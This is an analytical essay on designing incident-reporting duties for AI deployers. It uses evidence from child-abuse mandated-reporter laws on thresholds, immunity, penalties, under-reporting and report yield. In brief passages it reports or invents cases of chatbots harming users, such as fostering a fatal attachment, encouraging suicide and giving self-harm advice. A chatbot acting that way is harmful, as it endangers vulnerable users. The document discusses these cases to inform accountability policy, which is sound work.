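# Designing incident-reporting duties for AI deployers: evidence from mandated-reporter laws

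## What is a mandated reporter, and what has that to do with AI?

In October 2025 Jonathan Gavalas, a young man in Jupiter, Florida, killed himself after forming what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic attachment to Gemini, Google's chatbot. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it.

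Lawmakers have only begun to decide whether an AI company in that position should have to tell someone outside, and whom, but they have worked on a similar question about people for sixty years. A mandated reporter is a person whom the law requires to report suspected harm, usually child abuse, to an authority. For example, a teacher who notices belt marks on a pupil's legs must contact the child protection agency or the police even without proof, and in most US states she commits a crime if she knowingly fails to report.

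### How the duty grew

Mandated-reporter laws go back to "The Battered-Child Syndrome", a 1962 medical paper by the American paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and colleagues. The paper presented beaten children as patients with a diagnosable condition and advised doctors on what to do when they found it. Congress amended the Social Security Act the same year. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *New Directions in Child Abuse and Neglect Research* (2014), the amendments required every state to include child protection in its child welfare system.

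The first reporting laws followed in 1963, and by 1967 every state had one. *Child Abuse Reporting* (Besharov and Laumann, 1996) describes these early laws as applying only to physicians and only to serious or non-accidental injuries. Doctors seemed best able to tell a beating from a fall, and legislators knew that many did not report their suspicions. The American Medical Association objected to a duty on doctors alone, partly because it feared that parents would stop bringing injured children in for treatment. States later extended the duty to nurses, teachers and social workers.

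In 1974 Congress passed the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act, which gave states money for child protection if their laws met federal requirements. The act defined abuse to include mental injury, sexual abuse and neglect as well as physical injury. Congress added more conditions when it renewed the act, and by 2014 a state had to meet more than twenty. Some states went further and required every adult to report suspected abuse, a policy known as universal mandatory reporting.

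Besharov and Laumann report that as the laws expanded, the number of reports rose from about 150,000 in 1963 to about three million in 1993. They attribute most of the rise to the laws and the publicity campaigns around them, but concede that the early figures are too poor a baseline to show whether abuse itself became more common. Hardly anyone checked what expanding the laws achieved. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council listed broader mandated reporting among the policy changes that people seem never to question, with or without evidence for them.

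### The parts of a reporting duty

Anyone who drafts a reporting duty, whether for nurses or software companies, has to settle seven things: who must report, what event triggers the duty, how strong the evidence must be, who receives the report, how quickly it must arrive, what protects the reporter, and what happens to someone who fails to report. American states have settled all seven in their mandated-reporter laws, but their answers differ.

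About 46 states list the professions whose members must report suspected child abuse, according to the Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), a federal summary of state statutes. All 46 list health workers, 44 list school staff, 40 list police officers and 29 list clergy. Less expected entries include commercial film processors, in twelve states, and computer technicians, in six. About 17 states require anyone who suspects abuse to report it. Thirteen of those also list professions, and the other four are Indiana, New Jersey, North Carolina and Wyoming.

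Mandated reporters must usually report abuse or neglect that they come across in an official capacity. Some duties are much more specific: in five states, computer technicians must report if they see a computer-generated image of a child in sexual conduct. Legislators wrote that rule with repair shops rather than image generators in mind.

The threshold is the strength of evidence at which the duty to report begins, and it can range from suspicion to knowledge. States typically set it low, requiring a report when the reporter "suspects or has reason to believe" that someone has abused or neglected a child. Another common wording requires a report when the reporter knows of or observes conditions that would reasonably result in harm. Under either wording, the reporter does not have to prove anything and only passes on the facts behind the suspicion to the agency, which investigates.

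Reports go to the child protection agency or the police. According to an older summary by the Child Welfare Information Gateway, reports are due immediately, and every jurisdiction accepts an oral first report. Darkness to Light, an American charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, puts the usual limit at 24 to 48 hours and adds that some states ask for a written report afterwards.

Immunity is legal protection for someone who reports in good faith, even if the report proves wrong. Every state offers some form of it, because the 1974 act makes it a condition of federal money. A report is made in good faith if the reporter, to the best of their knowledge, had reason to believe that a child was being abused or neglected. Courts in about 17 states presume good faith unless someone proves otherwise, according to the Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Immunity for Persons Who Report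 Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023). Thirteen states expressly deny immunity to people who report maliciously or in bad faith.

According to the Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting of Child Abuse* (2019), about 49 states punished mandated reporters who knowingly or wilfully failed to report. Forty treated the failure as a misdemeanour or a similar offence. Where the reporting law set the penalty, jail terms ran from 30 days to five years and fines from $300 to $10,000. California's penalties are towards the lower end, with up to six months in a county jail, a $1,000 fine, or both. Seven states also let victims sue reporters for damages over a failure to report.

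Immunity and punishment both encourage reporting. An honest reporter faces little legal risk for a mistaken report but can face a fine or worse for staying silent. This creates a motive for defensive reporting, or reporting mainly to avoid blame or punishment for silence. About 29 states had penalties for false reports in their child protection laws, but these do little to reduce that motive because they apply only to people who lie on purpose.

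### Too few reports and too many

Under-reporting is the failure to report cases that meet the legal threshold. A 1986 national survey for the federal government, cited by Besharov and Laumann, found that professionals had not reported 56 per cent of the apparently abused or neglected children they saw. The figure looks worse than it is, because the same professionals reported more than 85 per cent of the fatal or serious physical abuse. But the survey figure leaves out children whose injuries nobody recognised.

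Over-reporting means reporting cases that do not meet the threshold or that the recipient cannot use. Yield is the share of reports that turn out to be substantiated or useful. A report is substantiated if investigators found enough evidence to support it. In the survey that Besharov and Laumann rely on, the yield of American child abuse reports in 1993 was about 34 per cent.

Yield is a rough measure of how often reporters are right. An agency may close a case as unsubstantiated because it could not find the family, had no time to investigate properly, or had no service to offer, so a low yield does not mean that two reporters in three were wrong. Few unsubstantiated reports are lies, and most come from well-meaning people who are unsure what the law covers.

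Besharov and Laumann argue that the American mandated-reporting system had too few reports and too many at the same time. They say each problem makes the other worse: weak reports take up investigators' time, serious cases wait, and professionals who see a poor response stop reporting. A reporting duty for AI could have the same problems, which is a reason not to judge it by the number of reports it produces.

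### Risk reports and failure reports

An AI provider is the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work or offers it to others, such as a school that gives its pupils a tutoring chatbot. The EU AI Act also uses these terms. One company can be both. Google, for example, built Gemini and offers it to the public.

Deployers can have two kinds of reports to make. A risk report concerns a particular person who is in danger or may be dangerous. A failure report concerns an AI system or other product that malfunctioned or contributed to harm. The examples below are invented.

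| Deployer | Risk report | Failure report |
|---|---|---|
| School | A head teacher tells the police that a pupil has used an image generator to make sexual pictures of classmates. | A school tells a regulator that its tutoring chatbot gave a pupil advice on self-harm. |
| Employer | A company tells the police that an employee has typed threats against a supervisor into the office assistant. | A company tells the workplace safety authority that its chatbot gave a cleaner the wrong instructions for mixing chemicals, and the cleaner was hurt. |
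| Platform | A chatbot company tells the police about a user whose conversations suggest coming violence. | A chatbot company tells a regulator that its product encouraged a user to attempt suicide. |

Two of the risk reports closely resemble real cases. Pupils at a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, made such pictures of their classmates. OpenAI suspended the account of the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but reportedly did not notify the police (Lior, 2026, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*).

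A single event can call for both kinds of report. If the complaint in the Gavalas case is accurate, a risk report could have gone to the emergency services while he was alive, and a failure report about Gemini's part in his death could have gone to a regulator afterwards. The emergency services need a name and an address within minutes, while a regulator can wait for days, may not need the name at all, and wants to know which version of the system was running and what it produced. If a statute requires reports of "incidents" without specifying which kind, the result will probably be a confused mix of the two.

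Child abuse reporting laws deal almost entirely with risk reports. Failure reports have closer models, such as the duty of American hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that medical devices may have caused.

### Why compare, and where the comparison is weak

Mandated-reporter laws are useful to anyone drafting a reporting duty for AI deployers because legislators have tried different lists of reporters, thresholds and penalties over the decades, which lets researchers compare them. No reporting duty for AI deployers is old enough to allow that. The older laws also show what happens when a duty that began with doctors and grave injuries expands to cover nearly everyone and nearly everything. Legislators who start with the gravest AI incidents may be tempted to expand their duty in the same way.

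There are three places, though, where the comparison may break down.

A mandated reporter is an individual, such as a teacher, so it is clear whose suspicion triggers the duty to report. This is less clear when the reporter is a company deploying AI. Software may flag a conversation and a contractor may glance at it, but the manager with the power to call the police may never hear of it. The statute therefore has to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. A smaller version of this problem arises in schools and hospitals under child abuse laws. By the Child Welfare Information Gateway's count, nine states have staff tell the head of the institution, who must then make the report, while ten have staff report to the authority first and then inform the institution. Seventeen states explicitly provide that no internal policy relieves the individual of the duty.

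Some provisions apply to institutions as well as individuals. Florida can fine a college or university up to $1 million for failing to report abuse on its property or at its events, or for stopping someone else from reporting it. New York gives immunity to "any person, official, or institution" that reports in good faith. But the typical penalty is a misdemeanour charge against one person, and it's far from obvious that a threat that deters a nurse would also deter a corporation.

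The second weakness is that mandated reporters mostly report other people, while deployers often have to report themselves. A teacher who reports a parent admits nothing, but a company that reports its own chatbot's failure gives evidence to regulators and to the lawyers of anyone who was hurt. Child abuse law offers little guidance on how to encourage self-reporting, and some of its rules discourage it. The Child Welfare Information Gateway found that 17 states give no immunity from prosecution to people suspected of committing the abuse themselves. The problem is greatest for failure reports, but it also affects risk reports. A report that a user is in danger also shows when the company knew of the danger, and the 38 flags on Gavalas's account now appear in a lawsuit against the company that raised them.

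AI platforms also differ from human mandated reporters in scale. Lior points out that a therapist sees dozens of patients, while AI platforms have hundreds of millions of users. Platforms detect cases with software, and at that scale even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Software that wrongly flagged one user in ten thousand would produce 10,000 mistaken cases among 100 million users. Human reviewers can discard some of these, but they are not clinicians, and even clinicians predict violence badly.

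A teacher cannot avoid seeing her pupils, but a company that monitors through software can also cut back its monitoring so that it never acquires the knowledge that would trigger the duty. Lior warns that an overbroad duty would reward companies for doing this, although she expects courts to be unsympathetic to wilful blindness. Schools and employers fall in between. They are responsible for hundreds or thousands of people rather than millions, and a teacher or manager may know the person an alert concerns, but where they use monitoring software they too can receive more alerts than anyone has time to read.

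## Why do people with a legal duty to report stay silent?

Between a sixth and more than half of mandated reporters, depending on the survey and the profession, admit that they have suspected child abuse at least once and not reported it. Few of them ignore the duty altogether. They usually withhold a case because the evidence seems thin or because they doubt that a report would help the child.

### How common silence is

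The fullest evidence still comes from a survey that is almost forty years old. In spring 1987, Zellman and Bell wrote to doctors, psychologists, social workers, school principals and heads of child care centres in 15 American states, and received 1,196 replies, a response rate of 59 per cent (*The Role of Professional Background, Case Characteristics, and Protective Agency Response*, 1990).

Almost 40 per cent of the respondents said they had at some time suspected abuse or neglect and decided not to report it, and 22 per cent had done so in the past year. The rate was highest among child psychiatrists (58 per cent) and lowest among paediatricians (30 per cent) and child care providers (24 per cent). But only 6 per cent of the sample had decided not to report a suspicion and had never reported one at any other time. A third had reported on some occasions and decided not to on others, and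 44 per cent had made at least one report and never decided against making one.

A survey like this depends on respondents' memory and honesty, and it can't count cases that nobody suspected, so a doctor who never recognises abuse is recorded as never having failed to report it. That may partly explain why child care providers did so well, since 39 per cent of them had neither reported a case nor held one back.

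Mawhinney and Fraser (2023), in *Engagement and Retention of Families in Universal Australian Nurse-Home-Visiting Services*, surveyed 129 Sydney nurses who work with families of young children. All of them knew about the duty and 93 per cent had made reports, but 17 per cent had suspected maltreatment and not reported it. That figure may be too low, because the nurses filled in the questionnaire in 2015 mostly at staff meetings, where some may have been reluctant to admit breaking the law. But some of the 17 per cent had done nothing wrong. The threshold for reporting in New South Wales is a risk of significant harm, and 4 per cent said they had not reported because the official decision tool advised that no report was necessary.

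*Factors that Influence Child Abuse Reporting* (Walsh and Jones, 2015) cites a large American study that avoided relying on memory by following primary care clinicians' cases as they arose. The clinicians did not report 27 per cent of the injuries they thought were likely or very likely caused by abuse.

*Factors that inhibit reporting of child maltreatment among dental health personnel* (Hokstad, Virtej and Brattabø, 2025), the most recent check, reviewed 34 studies published between 2013 and 2024. It found high rates of non-reporting almost everywhere, but the rates are hard to compare. In the United Arab Emirates, 68 per cent of the dentists who had suspected abuse had not reported it. The Scottish figure was 17 per cent, but that is a share of all the dentists surveyed, most of whom had never suspected abuse. Calculated the same way, the Emirates figure is 16.5 per cent. The reviewers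 did not grade the quality of the studies, and response rates ranged from 5 to 100 per cent.

Norwegian dental staff were as selective as Zellman and Bell's respondents. According to *Explaining the intention of dental health personnel to report suspected child maltreatment*, 60 per cent of 1,200 dentists and hygienists had sent at least one report, but about a third had failed to report a suspicion, on average about twice each.

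For the US National Incidence Studies, teachers, nurses, police officers and other professionals in a sample of counties describe the maltreated children they come across. Researchers then compare these children with the ones that child protection agencies investigated. Congress requires the Department of Health and Human Services to carry out the studies periodically, and the department's *Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (NIS-4)* (2010) lists four rounds of data, from 1979–80, 1986, 1993 and 2005–06.

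In the 1993 round of the National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (Sedlak and Broadhurst), child protective agencies had investigated only 26 per cent of the seriously injured children. Schools recognised more of the harmed children than any other source, but the agencies had investigated only 16 per cent of the children schools recognised.

These figures count investigations, so they are not rates of under-reporting. Ma explains in *Major Findings from the Fourth National Incidence Study* that the children without an investigation include some whom nobody reported and others whom the agency screened out after a report. This may partly explain why the 1993 figures look so much worse than the 1986 figure of 85 per cent for serious physical abuse, which counts reports. The studies also miss cases that no professional noticed, and they are out of date. APSAC (2023), an American professional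 society on child abuse, has called for a fifth round.

### What reporters say about reporting

Interviews explain silence better than surveys do, but they cannot show how common it is. McTavish and colleagues published a large synthesis of such interviews in 2017. They had originally planned to review studies of whether mandatory reporting works, but they searched eight databases up to November 2015 and found no controlled trials, cohort studies or case–control studies of its effect on children.

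One review found 44 articles, on 42 studies, that quoted reporters directly. The studies covered at least 1,088 people in twelve countries, including 231 physicians, 224 nurses and 156 teachers. Some 73 per cent of the articles described negative experiences with reporting, and 14 per cent described positive ones. In 30 per cent, reporters described bad outcomes for the child. Some children stayed at home and the abuse continued or got worse. Others went to foster homes that the reporter thought were worse than the family, and a few died after a report or after removal from home.

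These are percentages of articles, not of reporters. The 73 per cent includes any article that mentions a negative experience, and a quarter of the articles came from studies designed to find out what influences the decision to report. So we can't tell from the synthesis how often reports go wrong. Still, these accounts suggest that people who hold back aren't only making excuses. The reviewers disagreed about whether to give reporters any advice, since they had many accounts of harm and no evidence that reporting helps children. They eventually gave some because none of the studies had recommended against mandatory reporting.

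### Causes in the individual

Zellman and Bell asked the 492 respondents who had ever held back a report to rate possible reasons. The table shows the share who rated each reason very important.

| Reason for not reporting | Very important |
|---|---|
| Not enough evidence that abuse had occurred | 59.9% |
| Abuse or neglect not serious enough | 33.4% |
| Family had already accepted treatment | 24.2% |
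| Someone had already reported the case | 20.7% |
| Situation had resolved itself | 20.3% |
| Could help the child better myself | 19.3% |
| Report would disrupt treatment | 19.0% |
| Poor services at the child protection agency | 15.5% |
| Agency overreacts to reports | 8.0% |
| Discomfort with the family | 2.6% |
| Fear of a lawsuit for reporting | 2.5% |
| Reports take too much time | 1.2% |

Very few respondents chose the selfish reasons for not reporting. Zellman and Bell suspect that some wanted to seem selfless, both to the researchers and to themselves. Of the common reasons, the only one clearly consistent with the law was that someone else had already reported the case.

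Some people stay silent because they don't recognise less visible harm or are unsure what they have seen. Reporters in the McTavish synthesis struggled to identify "mild" physical abuse, emotional abuse, a child's exposure to violence between parents, and the abuse of disabled children. Doubt was also among the most common reasons for not reporting in the dental studies. In one Norwegian survey, 90 per cent of the dental staff who had held back from reporting said they were unsure of their own assessment. These reporters need to know the signs and have an experienced colleague to ask.

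**Waiting for proof.** Many interviewees wanted to see bruises or broken bones before they reported, although the law requires only reasonable suspicion. In Walsh and Jones's online survey of 556 American professionals, 41 per cent said that the lack of a physical sign would make them much less likely to report. The respondents were volunteers, so the exact percentage is unreliable. The 60 per cent in Zellman and Bell's table probably includes both people who broke the law by waiting for proof when they already had a reasonable suspicion and people who broke no law because their doubts never amounted to one.

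Zellman and Bell also gave their respondents invented cases and asked how likely they would be to report each one. The facts of the case predicted the answers much better than the respondent's characteristics did. Respondents were more inclined to report if the abuse was more severe or there had been earlier abuse, and much less inclined if the child retracted the accusation. This is worrying because a retraction is weak evidence that nothing happened. Mathews, Walsh and colleagues, in *Teachers Reporting Suspected Child Sexual Abuse*, describe how abusers often use threats or bribes to keep children quiet.

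Worked examples could clarify the threshold for reporting. However, Zellman and Bell warn that if written guidelines raise the threshold in practice, professionals would report fewer cases before serious harm occurs.

Ignorance of the law explains only some of the silence. In Zellman and Bell's survey, only 2 per cent of the people who had held back from reporting said that not knowing how to report was a very important reason. People may also know that a duty exists without knowing how to carry it out. *Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice Regarding Child Abuse Among Healthcare Workers*, a survey of 150 people in Oman, found that 93 per cent had heard of the country's child law but only 73 per cent knew the number of the reporting hotline. Of the Norwegian dental staff who had held back, 12 per cent thought that confidentiality prevented them from reporting, although under Norwegian law it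 does not.

Dynes, Rasiah and Knox (2023), in *When Attitudes Become Obstacles*, doubt that knowledge has much effect on reporting. Among American medical students and junior doctors, scores for knowledge of the duty and commitment to it were unrelated to how likely people said they were to report. Those with fewer fears about reporting said they were more likely to report. But the study relied on a single question about intentions, and two British surveys in the dental review suggest that knowledge does matter. Between 2005 and 2016, the share of paediatric dentists who cited ignorance of referral procedures fell from 30 to 12 per cent, and the share who had suspected maltreatment but never referred a case fell from 37 to 21 per cent. Something else may have caused the improvement. Posting a hotline number costs almost nothing, though, so it seems worth doing while the effect of training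 is still uncertain.

**Fear of damaging the relationship.** Professionals can lose a family's trust by reporting, and 49 per cent of Walsh and Jones's respondents said this would make them much less likely to report. Therapists have particular reason to worry, because a family that feels betrayed may leave treatment, when a report should often lead to treatment. The fear is realistic. In a national survey of American paediatricians cited by McTavish and colleagues, 40 per cent had lost patients after reporting, while only 2 per cent had faced a malpractice suit.

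Forsner, Elvhage and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Challenges When Suspecting Abuse and Neglect in School Children*, interviewed 32 Swedish school staff about 63 cases. The staff worried about making things worse for the child, about the parents and about their own safety. Those who scored higher on moral sensitivity, meaning concern for vulnerable people and awareness of how one's actions may affect them, felt more stress over deciding what to do. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that conscientious people may find reporting harder than others do.

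Immunity protects a doctor from a lawsuit, but the family can still change doctors. Practical support might help, such as a colleague who makes the report jointly with the person treating the child, or advice on how to tell the parents.

### Causes in the organisation

**Some people pass the matter to a superior.** The medical students and junior doctors in Dynes and colleagues' study mostly said they would consult a supervisor or administrator before reporting. When asked whether they would still report if their supervisors disagreed, their average answer was only slightly more positive than neutral. A supervisor can therefore stop a report just by disagreeing. Some of Walsh and Jones's respondents complained that their supervisors decided what to report, that supervisors differed on what counted, and that a concern had to pass through too many people.

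Consultation also has benefits. When Walsh and Jones asked what was useful about workplace reporting protocols, 17 per cent of the answers mentioned having a team to turn to. The remedy is to let staff ask for advice but leave the duty to report with the person who has the suspicion. Some states do this by barring internal policies from overriding that duty.

The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, which covered England and Wales and published its final report in 2022, found that institutions had often put their own reputations ahead of protecting children. England had no general law requiring people to report abuse, and the inquiry recommended one. Because the law let institutions decide whether to report, the inquiry's findings can't show how many would have behaved differently under a legal duty.

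Staff surveys show little of this. Among Norwegian dental staff who had held back from reporting, 13 per cent feared for the clinic's reputation and 11 per cent said they lacked support from its leader, while 49 per cent said the clinic had no procedure for sending reports. But an employee who passes on a concern may never learn why the manager did nothing, so surveys probably understate the problem.

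More training for staff won't help if the manager is the obstacle. The institution needs its own duty to report, with records that an outsider can inspect, and employees need protection if they bypass the manager. At least 14 US states amended their reporting laws after it emerged that people at Penn State University had failed to report sexual abuse by Jerry Sandusky, a football coach, and after similar cases elsewhere. According to Walsh and Jones, some of these states banned employers from retaliating against employees who report.

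The organisational causes are probably the most important for AI deployers, and they also have the least evidence. A manager deciding whether to report a failure of the company's own product also has the company's reputation to protect.

### Causes in the recipient

The most common worry in Walsh and Jones's survey was what would happen after the report. Just over half of the respondents said that doubts about whether a report would help the family made them much less likely to make one, and 47 per cent said the same about a bad past experience with the child protection agency. Zellman and Bell's respondents were also more likely to report consistently if they had a fairly good opinion of the agency.

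Some of this distrust has a basis. In 1988 Zellman and Bell's team visited agencies in six states and found almost all of them understaffed. Nearly every agency had raised its severity threshold for accepting cases. Callers often waited a long time on the phone, and experienced reporters learned that nothing would come of a report about moderate abuse or neglect. AFT, an American teachers' union, also objects that child protection may be the wrong agency to call. Every state requires teachers to report suspected maltreatment to child protection, but no one expects them to alert the housing department when a family is homeless.

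Yet reporters may be too pessimistic about whether an agency will act. The 2005–06 incidence study compared cases with the agencies' own screening standards (Sedlak, Mettenburg and colleagues, 2010). According to Walsh and Jones, it estimated that agencies would have investigated 80 per cent of the unreported cases if someone had reported them. However, a family can go through an investigation and receive no help.

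Reporters have little chance to correct their impressions, because agencies often don't tell them what happened after a report. Zellman and Bell recommend more feedback and a dedicated telephone line for mandated reporters. The larger remedy is money for staff and services. Pressuring reporters cannot replace that money and may add to the agencies' overload.

Zellman and Bell suggest that, unless agencies receive far more resources, knowledgeable professionals who report some cases and hold back others may be responding sensibly, even though they break the law. This argument is reasonable but has a serious weakness. Because holding back is illegal, professionals have a strong reason not to record the decision, so nobody can check later whether it was a good one. A law could instead let reporters hold back a borderline case if they record why.

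## Does a legal duty uncover more real cases, or only more reports?

A legal duty can do either. In 2009 Western Australia first required a few professions to report child sexual abuse, and investigators then confirmed about twice as many cases reported by those professions as before. Pennsylvania widened a much older duty in 2015. Over the next five years, its investigators looked into possible sexual abuse of 12,600 more children than in the previous five, but the number of victims they confirmed did not rise.

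### What becomes of four million reports

American agencies receive about 4 million referrals of suspected maltreatment a year, accept about 2 million for an investigation or some other response, and substantiate about 600,000, according to Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024). Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) gives the federal figures for fiscal year 2024 as 4.365 million referrals, 2,058,720 reports that got a response and 532,228 children whom investigators judged to be victims. Confirmed cases don't always rise when referrals do. Vivrette (2026) found in *Reports of Substantiated or Indicated Child Maltreatment in the United States Declined* that confirmed cases fell again in 2023 although referrals had risen for two years.

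The yield depends heavily on the denominator. By Child Trends' round numbers, it is 30 per cent of accepted reports but only 15 per cent of referrals. *Good Intentions, Harmful Consequences*, by the advocacy group Children's Rights, divides the number of victims in 2024 by the 7.7 million children named in referrals and gets 7 per cent. A regulator that collects reports about AI should choose its denominator before the first report arrives, so that critics and defenders of the duty don't each choose their own.

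An unsubstantiated report can still be true, because agencies close some cases without finding out what happened. Besharov and Laumann describe a New York caseworker who closed what she called "an easy case" because she could not find the mother at the address on file. A five-month-old in that family, Jeffrey Harden, later died of scalds and broken ribs. In the studies of sexual abuse reports that Besharov and Laumann cite, at most 4 to 10 per cent of reports were deliberate lies.

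Investigators can also substantiate reports that are false. According to the news organisation ProPublica, a substantiated finding in Pennsylvania is a caseworker's own judgement that the allegation is more likely than not to be true, and a judge may later dismiss it.

### Average and marginal yield

The yield of all reports together, or average yield, says little about whether a change in the law was worthwhile, because it mixes the reports people would have made anyway with the ones the change produced. The marginal yield covers only the added reports:

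marginal yield = (confirmed cases after − confirmed cases before) ÷ (reports after − reports before)

In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 reports a year and confirms 300 cases. The legislature then widens the duty, and the agency receives 1,500 reports and confirms 320 cases. The 500 added reports brought only 20 more confirmed cases, a marginal yield of 4 per cent, while the average yield across all reports fell more moderately, from 30 to 21 per cent.

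Whether 4 per cent is acceptable depends on the burden the other 480 reports impose. If they are failure reports about a chatbot, they mostly take up staff time, and some may still be useful because they show how often a fault recurs. If they are risk reports about families, investigators have visited 480 households.

The formula also assumes that the agency handles the original 1,000 reports as well as it did before, which may not be true. Besharov and Laumann report that between 1989 and 1993, the number of reports in New York City rose from 40,217 to 52,472 while the number of substantiated cases fell from 14,026 to 8,326. The marginal yield was negative, but the added reports alone could not have lowered it below zero. Besharov and Laumann blame overloaded investigators, though a stricter standard of proof would also have reduced the number of substantiated cases. A low marginal yield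 can therefore reflect changes at the agency as well as poor reports.

### A duty where there was none

Before 2009, nobody in Western Australia had a legal duty to report child abuse. From 1 January 2009, doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers had to report if they believed on reasonable grounds that someone had sexually abused a child. Reporting physical abuse remained voluntary.

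Mathews, Lee and Norman compared the three years before the change with the four years after it. *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* (2020), a later article on the same state, gives their results as yearly averages, with reports from the five professions rising by a factor of 3.7, investigations tripling, and substantiated cases doubling.

For every 100 reports before the law there were 370 after it, while the number of confirmed cases doubled. The share of reports that led to a confirmed case therefore fell by almost half. An added report was a little over a third as likely to lead to a confirmed case as a report under the old system, so the added reports were lower in quality but still useful.

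Some of the doubling in confirmed cases could be a shift between reporters, with teachers now reporting what a grandmother would have reported anyway. The 2020 article makes this less likely because it counts children reported by anyone, under a duty or not, and that rate rose from about 310 per 100,000 children in 2006–2008 to 540 in 2009–2010 and 630 in 2011–2012. The yearly number ranged from 1,502 to 3,580 children. However, the article doesn't follow these children to the end of an investigation, so it doesn't rule out a shift between reporters among confirmed cases.

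Publicity is harder to rule out. The article compares Western Australia with Victoria, which had required reports of both sexual and physical abuse since 1993. Victoria's rate of sexual abuse reports was steady at about 335 per 100,000 until 2009, then climbed to 580 by 2012, although the law had not changed. Several public inquiries had put child abuse in the news, and such coverage can evidently raise reporting by more than two-thirds. Western Australia's rise began in 2009, a year before Victoria's, which suggests that the law caused it. But the state had also trained professionals and encouraged reporting beforehand, and comparing yearly totals cannot separate the effect of those efforts from the effect of the law.

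Physical abuse, which Western Australians had no duty to report, provides a partial check. Reports of it rose from about 350 to 485 per 100,000 in 2009, then fell to 380–400 by 2011–2012. General alarm about child abuse would probably have kept reports of both physical and sexual abuse high. But a campaign aimed at sexual abuse could have produced this pattern even without a duty.

In the Canadian study *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?*, Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues (2018) avoid the problem of substantiation by starting from the victims. They used a 2012 survey that asked 18,561 adults about physical abuse, sexual abuse and violence between parents before they were 16, and whether they had seen or talked to anyone from a child protection organisation about difficulties at home. Among those who described maltreatment, 4.1 per cent of people born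 by 1965, the year of Canada's first reporting law, had had such contact, compared with 15.3 per cent of people born after their province introduced a duty. For people who had suffered all three kinds of maltreatment, the figures were 16.6 and 47.8 per cent.

Contact also rose among people who described no maltreatment, from 1.1 to 2.9 per cent, though some of them may have suffered neglect, which the survey left out. On these figures, the agencies reached many more maltreated children, while contact with others rose fairly little. Tonmyr and colleagues conclude that the laws increased contact, but their design can't establish this because child protection services and public attitudes were changing over the same decades. Even in the youngest group, about 85 per cent of people who described maltreatment recalled no contact.

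### Extending a duty that already exists

Every American state already requires some professionals to report, so comparing states with and without universal mandatory reporting measures only the effect of extending the duty to everyone else.

Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, compared states with and without universal reporting laws, using national data on 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013. Neither the rate of reports nor the rate of confirmed reports differed between the two groups. Members of the public were more likely to make reports in states with universal laws. Investigators in those states were less likely to confirm a given report, and the drop was almost twice as large for reports from the public as for reports from professionals.

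Sample size is one likely reason that individual reports were less likely to be confirmed while the overall rates showed no difference. A comparison of only about fifty states and territories can easily miss a real difference in rates, whereas a sample of 204,414 children can reveal a small difference in the chance of confirmation.

An earlier study, Palusci and Vandervort's *Universal reporting laws and child maltreatment report rates in large U.S. counties* (2014), found higher rates of both total and confirmed reports in counties in universal-reporting states. It used data for 2000 and adjusted for poverty, crime and other local conditions. When it separated the types of maltreatment, only confirmed neglect was higher, so neither study found that universal reporting uncovered more physical abuse. Child Trends, using 2019 data on all types of maltreatment, found no overall link between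 universal reporting and the chance that investigators substantiated an accepted report.

All three studies compare different places at one point in time, so none can show what changed when a state adopted a universal law. States with such laws may also define abuse differently or require stronger evidence to confirm it. ProPublica writes that the 2017 study found universal requirements "led to" more unfounded reports, but the study's design can't establish that the requirements caused the increase.

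Pennsylvania allows a comparison of the same state before and after a change in its reporting law. After the Sandusky scandal at Penn State, legislators extended the duty to report to almost any adult who works or volunteers with children, broadened the definition of abuse and raised the penalties for failing to report. They also required staff to report directly to the state. Under the old law, telling a supervisor was enough, and a report about Sandusky had got lost that way, according to Center for Health Journalism's *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (2017).

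ProPublica and NBC News compared federal data for 2010–2014 and 2015–2019. The number of children investigated for possible sexual abuse rose from 29,766 to 42,366, while the number of confirmed victims barely changed, from 10,410 to 10,399. The share of investigated children who were confirmed as victims fell from 35 to 25 per cent, and the additional investigations yielded effectively no additional confirmed victims.

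The result for all abuse and serious neglect was a little better. Investigations covered nearly 200,000 children, 72 per cent more than in the previous five years, and caseworkers confirmed about 6,000 more victims, or roughly 7 for every 100 additional children investigated. Todd Stephens, a Republican legislator who helped lead the reform, calls them "6,000 kids who are getting help who might not have otherwise". Some of them, however, may be victims only under the new definition. The reform lowered the threshold for counting neglect as abuse from endangering a child's "life or development" to threatening the child's "well-being".

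The before-and-after design also lacks a comparison state. Publicity from Sandusky's 2012 trial may already have raised reporting in the earlier period. If sexual abuse was becoming less common, a flat count of victims could hide better detection. There is a good case for reporting directly rather than through a supervisor, but the legislature changed so much at once that the figures can't show whether this change helped by itself.

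### Why the results may differ

| | Western Australia | Universal-reporting states | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier or underlying duty | None | Listed professionals | Listed professionals |
| People added | Doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers, police | All other adults | Almost anyone who works or volunteers with children |
| Harm covered | Sexual abuse | Child maltreatment in general | Child maltreatment, more broadly defined |
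| Comparison | Before and after | With and without the law | Before and after |
| Confirmed cases | Doubled, from the named professions | No difference found for physical abuse | No rise for sexual abuse; about 6,000 more children overall |

The most convincing explanation for the different results is that the two places started from different points. Pennsylvania's doctors had been under a duty to report for half a century by 2015, so the most easily recognised cases were probably already reaching the agency, whereas in Western Australia they were not. The type of harm can't explain the whole difference, because added reports of sexual abuse led to more confirmed victims in Western Australia but not in Pennsylvania.

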